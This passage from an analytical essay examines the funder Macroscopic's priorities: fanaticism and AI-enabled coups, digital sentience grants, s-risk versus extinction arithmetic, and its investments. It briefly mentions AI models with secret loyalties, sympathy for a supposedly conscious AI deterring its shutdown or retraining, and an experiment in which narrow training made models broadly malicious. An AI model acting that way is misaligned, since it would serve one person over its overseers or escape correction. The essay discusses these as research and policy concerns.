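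Both measures guard against threats from outside the companies and countries that lead in AI, but do nothing about a malevolent company head or president who already has lawful access. For that case, the essay cites proposals from the research organisation Forethought for preventing AI-enabled coups. Developers would train models to refuse to help seize power, and auditors would check the models for secret loyalties to a single person. The essay also acknowledges that export controls can raise tensions with China and push it to make its own chips. Elsewhere it treats war between great powers as one of the main ways fanatics gain influence, so a badly handled chip policy could worsen the problem it is meant to solve.

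Any dollar figure for Macroscopic's spending on this programme would be a guess. The entry's short list of past grants includes the Institute for Law and AI but gives no amount or purpose for the grant. The fanaticism essay suggests that AI systems built to obey the law would refuse to help with a coup, which is one possible reason for it.

### Is fanaticism the right target?

One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that the essay aims at the wrong target. If obedient AI is dangerous in a fanatic's hands, the commenter wrote, the remedy is to make every powerful decision-maker accountable, whatever they believe. Filtering out bad beliefs would raise the question of who decides which ideologies count as fanatical. Replying to a similar argument on LessWrong, one co-author held that the values of whoever holds power matter most, and argued that a great imbalance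 of power had led to a fairly peaceful order under liberal norms but to genocide under fanatical ones.

The reply explains why values matter but not who should judge them. The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the essay's proposals include the separation of powers, the rule of law and safeguards against coups, all of which restrain ambitious cynics as well as true believers. Clare Diane's related work on malevolence questions the idea that one must choose between better governance and reducing the influence of dangerous people.

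A sociologist from Indonesia raised the more awkward case of the anti-communist massacres there in 1965 and 1966, which Western powers encouraged and which killed between 500,000 and a million people. The sociologist argued that worldviews whose adherents see them as rational and universal can be as dangerous as open zealotry. Althaus agreed that the killings were among the century's worst atrocities, but attributed them to fanatical anti-communism and called them a failure of democracies to live up to their principles.

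Another reader pointed out that Marxists defend their own record in the same way. Althaus answered that democracies had to hide such operations from their own legislatures and voters, while Marxism-Leninism sets out to concentrate power and remove the checks on it. This distinction between the two systems is fair, but it does less to defend the concept of fanaticism. In this exchange the concept applied to the leaders of stable democracies, so it gives little guidance on whom to keep away from powerful AI.

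A footnote in the essay says that effective altruism, its authors' own circle, might itself become fanatical. Althaus pointed to this footnote after a reader warned that people who believe in a nearly infinite future could use that belief to justify any means in the present.

### How AI systems could suffer without anyone wishing it

Another objection in the comments bears directly on Macroscopic's work on AI welfare. The reader observed that suffering among wild animals far exceeds anything ideologues have caused, and asked why deliberate harm should come first. Althaus replied that people who love nature do not want animals to suffer and would probably accept a change that removed the suffering while preserving nature, whereas fanatics would not accept such a compromise.

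The case for AI welfare is an objection to this reply. Factory farming persists although almost nobody wants animals to suffer, because reducing the suffering costs money and the animals have no say. If some AI systems can suffer, their owners could neglect them in the same way without any cruelty, which would be an incidental s-risk.

Scale makes the risk astronomical. Anyone with enough chips can copy a program, whereas an animal has to be bred and fed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies run a trillion copies of a system that has a 1 per cent chance of being able to suffer. The expected number of copies that can suffer is ten billion. But the copies share one design, so probably either all of them can suffer or none can. In that case, there is a 1 per cent chance of a trillion victims at once, and people could go years without noticing any sign of a problem.

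The Digital Minds Newsletter reports a survey of 67 experts who expected the total capacity of digital minds for welfare to grow rapidly once such minds exist. This suggests that there may be little time to make rules after the first ones appear. It is not a forecast of suffering, because capacity for welfare includes happiness.

### The NYU endowment and the Digital Sentience Consortium

Macroscopic made its clearest grant in this field in May 2024, when it was called Polaris Ventures. It gave $1 million towards a $6 million endowment for New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program. The other $5 million came from The Navigation Fund, a nonprofit that supports AI safety and animal welfare, according to *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*. The programme, which had started in 2022, became a permanent centre under the philosopher Jeff Sebo. The endowment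 does more to make the centre permanent than to make it large, since a payout of 4 per cent a year would provide $240,000.

The centre's mission, quoted in Daily Nous' *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center* (2024), includes studying the "sentience and moral status of nonhumans, including animals and AIs". The student newspaper Washington Square News (2024) described Polaris as investing in projects that aim to build "compassion for all sentient beings", but did not say whom it was quoting. If the phrase was Polaris's own, it is closer to a concern with suffering in any kind of mind than the "quality of life of future generations" in its older descriptions.

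A year later Macroscopic helped to fund a whole field. On 28 May 2025 the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, which it hosted in collaboration with Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund. The Digital Minds Newsletter calls it the first large-scale funding call devoted to AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. It had three tracks:

- *Research fellowships* gave scientists with doctorates, and some legal scholars and social scientists, one or two years of support. Those paid through a university would get $55,000 to $100,000 a year, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.
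- *Career transition fellowships* offered a living stipend to people who wanted to move into the field.
- *Grants for applied work* could pay for new organisations, new programmes at existing ones, or academic projects.

Longview's calls describe what the partners wanted to fund, but not who won or how much each partner paid. One clue to the demand is a notice, reproduced in the grants database Granted AI, in which Longview says that about $2.5 million of vetted proposals from the Consortium were still unfunded. So a shortage of money, as well as of good ideas, was holding the field back.

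A second round closed on 24 July 2026, with typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for Proposals* does not mention Macroscopic, and *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* presents the round as Longview's own. The request refers to unnamed donors, who may include Macroscopic. By the time the round closed, the Navigation Fund had passed its work on the subject to the Astera Institute, another research funder.

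### Acting without a test for consciousness

The main difficulty is that there is no accepted way to tell whether an AI system is conscious. Longview acknowledges this in its 2026 call and adds that there is no reliable way to find out what a sentient system's experiences would be like. Asking the system is not enough, because language models learn from human writing and can describe pain fluently whether or not they feel any.

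If people wrongly dismiss the possibility of conscious AI, they may build the trillion victims in the example above. If they wrongly believe a dangerous system is conscious, sympathy may make them hesitate to shut it down or retrain it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of conscious AI and that developers should avoid creating the illusion of it. The philosopher Robert Long replied that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. The two claims are compatible, because companies could develop conscious systems in a few years even if there is no evidence of them today.

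The funders support work that would be useful whichever side is right. Freitas-Groff explained in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full time, and that society might soon make decisions about AI systems that would be hard to reverse. Training more researchers is therefore the first priority. Longview Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* also asks for comparisons of AI systems' structure with what theories of consciousness require, and for studies of whether models can report accurately on themselves. A researcher could, for instance, change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes to match.

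The research most relevant to s-risks is on valence, the quality that makes an experience good or bad. A conscious system whose experiences were all neutral could not suffer, however many copies there were. The 2026 announcement calls valence especially neglected compared with consciousness.

Some measures are possible without answering either question. Companies can make "if-then" commitments, promising now to take certain steps if certain evidence appears later. They can also try out precautions that take little effort, such as Anthropic's decision to let its models end some conversations, and check whether these create new risks. The 2026 round focuses less on pure philosophy of mind and more on how law and politics should respond if the science remains this uncertain.

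In a forum exchange about grants for work on digital minds, one commenter called broad field-building nearly worthless. The commenter expected it to attract people who study whether today's systems are conscious, and thought the important question was which minds will eventually fill the universe. Another participant found the distinction odd. The value of research on present systems depends on how long early choices about AI last. If the first laws and training practices become the model for later ones, this research could affect an enormous number of future minds. If people reconsider all of those choices once AI is much more capable, the research may help only the systems of the next few years, in which case it would do little to reduce s-risks.

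## How the approach differs from that of funders focused on extinction

Three years before CERR began, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued in their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk that people who care strongly about suffering should prioritize s-risks over extinction risks. Althaus later co-founded CERR with Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the charitable funding platform Manifund. The digest is firmer evidence of Althaus's role than the forum comment described above.

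Macroscopic has also endorsed the moral outlook behind the article. In its 2025 job advertisement *Operations Manager*, it asked applicants for "alignment with our values: suffering-focused ethics and longtermism". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The advertisement states these values much more directly than any of the organisation's mission statements.

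### The argument for putting s-risks first

Preventing extinction makes a large future more likely, but it does not reliably make that future better. Althaus and Gloor compare it to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets lead to a utopia on almost any moral view, others lead to vast happiness with some serious suffering, and the worst lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. In this analogy, reducing s-risks means removing bad tickets from the draw.

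Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. If someone thinks it takes 100 units of happiness to outweigh each unit of suffering, but expects the future to contain only 50, the average ticket has negative value for them.

Althaus and Gloor also make the practical points in DiGiovanni's guide that the worst outcomes may be easier to avoid and that few people work on preventing them. When they wrote, they knew of only one organisation focused mainly on s-risks.

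People who expect the future to be good reply that almost everyone prefers happiness to suffering and that technology has improved many lives. They add that a future civilisation would create good outcomes on purpose, whereas the worst outcomes require things to go wrong in specific ways. Althaus and Gloor partly agree. They think the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, perhaps much more, if one weighs extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally. But they object to the confidence of some prominent effective altruists, who privately put the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. They argue that such an extreme estimate would need enormous evidence, and that factory farming shows technology can make life much worse for those without a say.

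Althaus and Gloor also suspect that people avoid thinking about s-risks because the subject is depressing. That may explain why few people work on s-risks, but it is poor evidence about how likely s-risks are, since people drawn to grim scenarios can be biased too.

### A worked comparison of two grants

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct, which has value 0, a 1 per cent chance that an s-risk occurs, which has value −*k*, and an 89 per cent chance that the future is good, which has value +1. The number *k* combines how much suffering the s-risk involves with how much moral weight one gives to suffering.

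An extinction grant cuts the probability of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent. It does not affect which kind of future the survivors get, so the freed percentage point goes to the good future and the s-risk in the ratio 89 to 1. An s-risk grant of the same size cuts the probability of the s-risk from 1 to 0.9 per cent and makes the good future more likely by the same amount. Each grant thus removes a tenth of its target risk. The gains are:

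- *Extinction grant:* 0.01 × (89 − *k*)/90
- *S-risk grant:* 0.001 × (1 + *k*)

If *k* is 1, so that the s-risk is as bad as the good future is good, the extinction grant gains 0.0098 and the s-risk grant 0.002. The two gains are equal at *k* = 8. At *k* = 20, the s-risk grant gains 0.021, almost three times as much as the extinction grant. Above *k* = 89, the extinction grant does harm, because the small added chance of an s-risk outweighs the much larger added chance of a good future.

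Between 8 and 89, both grants do good and the s-risk grant does more. A funder in that range can put s-risks first and still be glad that others work on extinction. The range moves when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | S-risk grant is better if *k* exceeds | Extinction grant does harm if *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 89 |
| The s-risk has probability 0.1 per cent, and the s-risk grant still removes a tenth of it | 89 | 899 |
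| The s-risk grant removes half of the 1 per cent risk | about 1 | 89 |
| Extinction has value −1 instead of 0 | 17 | 179 |

The two camps disagree about nearly all of these inputs. Optimists tend to give the s-risk a lower probability and *k* a lower value. People who prioritise s-risks answer that a given sum should remove more of the risk because so few others work on s-risks. If the sum removed half the risk, even someone who set *k* at 1 would be roughly indifferent between the grants.

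The last row matters most for AI. A pandemic that killed everyone might simply leave Earth without people, but an AI that did so could go on to settle other star systems, and Althaus and Gloor worry that its worker machines and simulations might suffer. If so, suffering-focused funders have a further reason to prevent extinction by AI. Disaster shelters are a less attractive way to prevent extinction on their view, because the survivors might rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races. That would raise the s-risk's share of the freed probability above 1 part in 90.

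The value of +1 is controversial too. Some people see no value in creating new happy lives, so they would give the good future a value of about 0. The extinction grant could then only do harm in this example, unless one also counts the deaths of people alive today. Most people do count those deaths, and they are a strong reason to prevent extinction whatever happens in the distant future.

Moral uncertainty supports both kinds of grant. Suppose a donor is 90 per cent confident that *k* is 1 and gives a 10 per cent chance to its being 100. The average is 10.9, so the s-risk grant has the higher expected value, although the donor is 90 per cent sure that the extinction grant is better. Many people distrust a method that lets an unlikely view decide the outcome because its numbers are large. Althaus and Gloor suggest imagining a moral parliament instead, in which each view has votes in proportion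 to its plausibility. They expect suffering reduction to get many votes, and so a significant share of resources.

They also say that uncertainty gives people who care strongly about suffering a reason to welcome some work on survival, because extinction is final and a surviving civilisation could learn more about ethics and change its plans. This argument is weakest for some of the futures that worry Macroscopic, since a fanatic with permanent power would be unlikely to reconsider.

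### How plausible are s-risks?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assessed the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda on conflict between AI systems and thought it made sense for people whose ethics imply that s-risks far outweigh existential risks. For people who think s-risks are worse, but not overwhelmingly so, Shah expected other technical safety research to do more good. Shah worried more about an amoral AI that does not care about people, because that failure seemed both more likely and easier to address with technical work.

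Shah saw few plausible paths to an s-risk. In Shah's view, an amoral AI would have little reason to make humans suffer when it could let them cease to exist, and there was little reason to expect an immoral one. Shah considered conflict and carried-out threats the most plausible path, and thought the agenda addressed neglected problems in that area.

Althaus and Gloor answer the point about amoral AI by arguing that an AI indifferent to suffering would create nonhuman minds that suffer if doing so helped its goals even slightly. Their precedent is natural selection, an amoral process that filled the world with suffering animals. They also argue that the probabilities of many unlikely scenarios can add up. If there were ten independent paths to an s-risk, each with a 0.5 per cent probability, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 5 per cent.

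The addition is correct, but the paths are not independent. Several require that digital minds can suffer, and if that is false, those paths all fail. Another weakness, which Althaus and Gloor acknowledge, is that an indifferent AI might also create happy minds by accident. They think suffering is the more likely by-product and would matter more to anyone who gives it even somewhat greater priority than happiness.

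A reader raised a similar objection with Shah, arguing that if an intergalactic civilisation used 0.01 per cent of its resources to run simulations full of suffering, the total could still far exceed all suffering on Earth so far. Shah replied that the doubt applied to the biggest s-risks, in which something optimises for suffering on a wide scale. This narrows the disagreement considerably. S-risks that arise as side effects may be fairly likely but have a lower *k*, while deliberate ones could have an enormous *k* and a tiny probability.

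Shah's doubt about immoral AI looks weaker now. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues described above, training models on a narrow coding task made them broadly malicious, though nobody had designed them to be. Bad advice from a chatbot is, however, still very far from suffering on an astronomical scale.

### Where the money goes

Macroscopic is much smaller than the largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving, and smaller than Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors. The sums below come from Manifund's 1 November 2026 edition, which describes many of its figures as best guesses.

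| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Preventing global catastrophes from AI and biotechnology |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Managing emerging technologies safely; also digital minds and nuclear weapons |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million | AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems; also democracy and animal welfare |

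On these figures, Macroscopic gave about a fourteenth as much as Coefficient in 2025 and will give at most a tenth as much in 2026. The comparison is rough because the totals cover different things. Coefficient's $1 billion includes biosecurity, according to a recruitment notice from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that it has since removed. Macroscopic's ceiling of $100 million includes investments and animal welfare, according to its 2026 job advertisement, *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*. The $30 million for 2025 may also include investments. The EA Forum entry describes it as grants, but Macroscopic wrote in its 2025 job advertisement that the sum went to both grants and "impact investing".

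None of the three funders says that it cares only about extinction. Open Philanthropy wrote that it considered itself responsible for any global catastrophe that funding could have prevented. Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. 80,000 Hours' *Longview Philanthropy* describes the funder's focus as challenges that could transform the future for many generations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, is closer to a funder focused on extinction, since most of its grants aim to reduce existential risk from AI. But its stated goal includes both the survival and the flourishing of sentient life.

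Macroscopic put $15 million into the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021, when few large donors treated conflict between AI systems as a field of its own, and it has since backed work on digital minds. A small funder might choose such neglected subjects without any special concern for suffering, because its money makes more difference where Coefficient has not already funded the obvious projects. These choices are therefore only modest evidence of Macroscopic's ethics, whereas the 2025 job advertisement is strong evidence.

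Other funders have since taken up some of the same areas. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and their partners opened the joint call on multi-agent safety described above, although Manifund had found no announcement of winners by November. Longview runs a private fund for digital minds, open to donors who give over $100,000. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, which has a commitment of €50 million over three to seven years, lists the concentration of power among its concerns. But Manifund does not list malevolent people or fanatical ideologies as a priority of any other funder it profiles, so Macroscopic's work on them remains the most distinctive part of its programme.

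### Investments and grants that fit the contrast poorly

CERR bought shares in Anthropic alongside people who finance the extinction-focused funders it is contrasted with. According to Anthropic, Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, and CERR took part along with Dustin Moskovitz, who is Coefficient's main funder with Cari Tuna. The company said the money would pay for research on making AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret. According to Anthropic, Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of FTX, led the next round, in which CERR and Tallinn invested again.

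Macroscopic has also invested in Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Gray Swan, which tests how well they resist attack. This work could help reduce s-risks, because a deceptive AI is harder to bargain with and a model that is vulnerable to attack is easier for malevolent people to misuse. But funders worried about extinction want the same tests, and the foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund has also given Apollo a grant.

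The governance grants overlap in the same way. Macroscopic has supported the Institute for Law and AI, and the Astralis Foundation funds the institute's team working on the European Union. According to Manifund, governance is the only AI programme named on Macroscopic's staff page, and it has one grants director listed. The field that Macroscopic shares most with other funders is therefore also prominent in its own organisation.

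The most striking case is the autumn 2026 call for proposals on middle powers, which the Astralis Foundation ran with Macroscopic. It offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The two funders have not said in the call how they divided the cost. According to the call, AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research within a decade. Each generation could then build the next one faster, and the countries that control these systems could gain power very quickly. The United States and China will almost certainly build the first ones, but countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands have some leverage through chip supply chains, capital, technical talent and diplomacy. They could also test AI systems independently or check whether the great powers keep an agreement.

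The call lists dangers ranging from unchecked power to human extinction, but not s-risks. Unchecked power is still directly related to Macroscopic's concern about malevolent and fanatical rulers, and the plan to help great powers coordinate might reduce the risk of conflict.

### Convergence, compromise or returns

Convergence is the best-supported explanation for the grants. Althaus and Gloor point out that some AI safety work may reduce both the chance of extinction and the chance that a misaligned AI causes vast suffering. Work that increases global stability may also improve both the odds of survival and the quality of the future. On this reasoning, a suffering-focused funder could support work on AI law and middle powers for its own reasons. Althaus is a founder of Macroscopic, which makes the explanation more credible, but the organisation has not given it as the reason for any of these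 grants.

The grants could also be a moral compromise, in which Macroscopic supports work that matters more to others in return for their goodwill or help. Althaus and Gloor urge people who prioritise s-risks to cooperate closely with those who want humanity to have a great future, and not to fight their efforts. Macroscopic's partners have also helped with its priorities, as Longview did when it hosted the Digital Sentience Consortium. But there is no known exchange of favours, and funders often fund the same projects simply because they agree about them.

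A third possibility is that Macroscopic's mission has broadened. In a general recruiting text from mid-2026, the organisation describes its team as "value-aligned" without naming the values, and does not mention suffering-focused ethics. This differs slightly from the 2025 advertisement, but the two texts served different purposes, and a fast-growing organisation may want to avoid putting off applicants. Macroscopic's current focus areas are also what one would expect if its values had not changed.

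Financial returns could explain Macroscopic's investments but not its grants. Anthropic closed its initial public offering on 20 November, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). The company was worth about $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Macroscopic may have sold some or all of its shares before the offering, and no figure for its holding is public.

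Macroscopic's spending suggests that it has become richer since 2022. In July of that year, the EA Forum put its assets at about $200 million, which would last only two years at $100 million a year. Yet Macroscopic expects to spend significantly more in future and, according to Manifund, does not seek donations. The extra money may well have come from gains on its Anthropic shares, though a large private gift could also explain it. Macroscopic may have had motives besides profit for buying the shares, since it calls its investing "impact investing" and Anthropic presented itself to early investors as a safety research company.

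A funder of AI policy that holds shares in an AI company can have a conflict of interest, because a strict law might lower the value of those shares. To keep its policy funding independent of any financial interest, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and its partner Good Ventures would by default donate their equity in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund mentions no such rule at Macroscopic.

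Macroscopic may not be the only funder with this exposure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would reduce the budgets of funders focused on s-risks and those focused on extinction at the same time.
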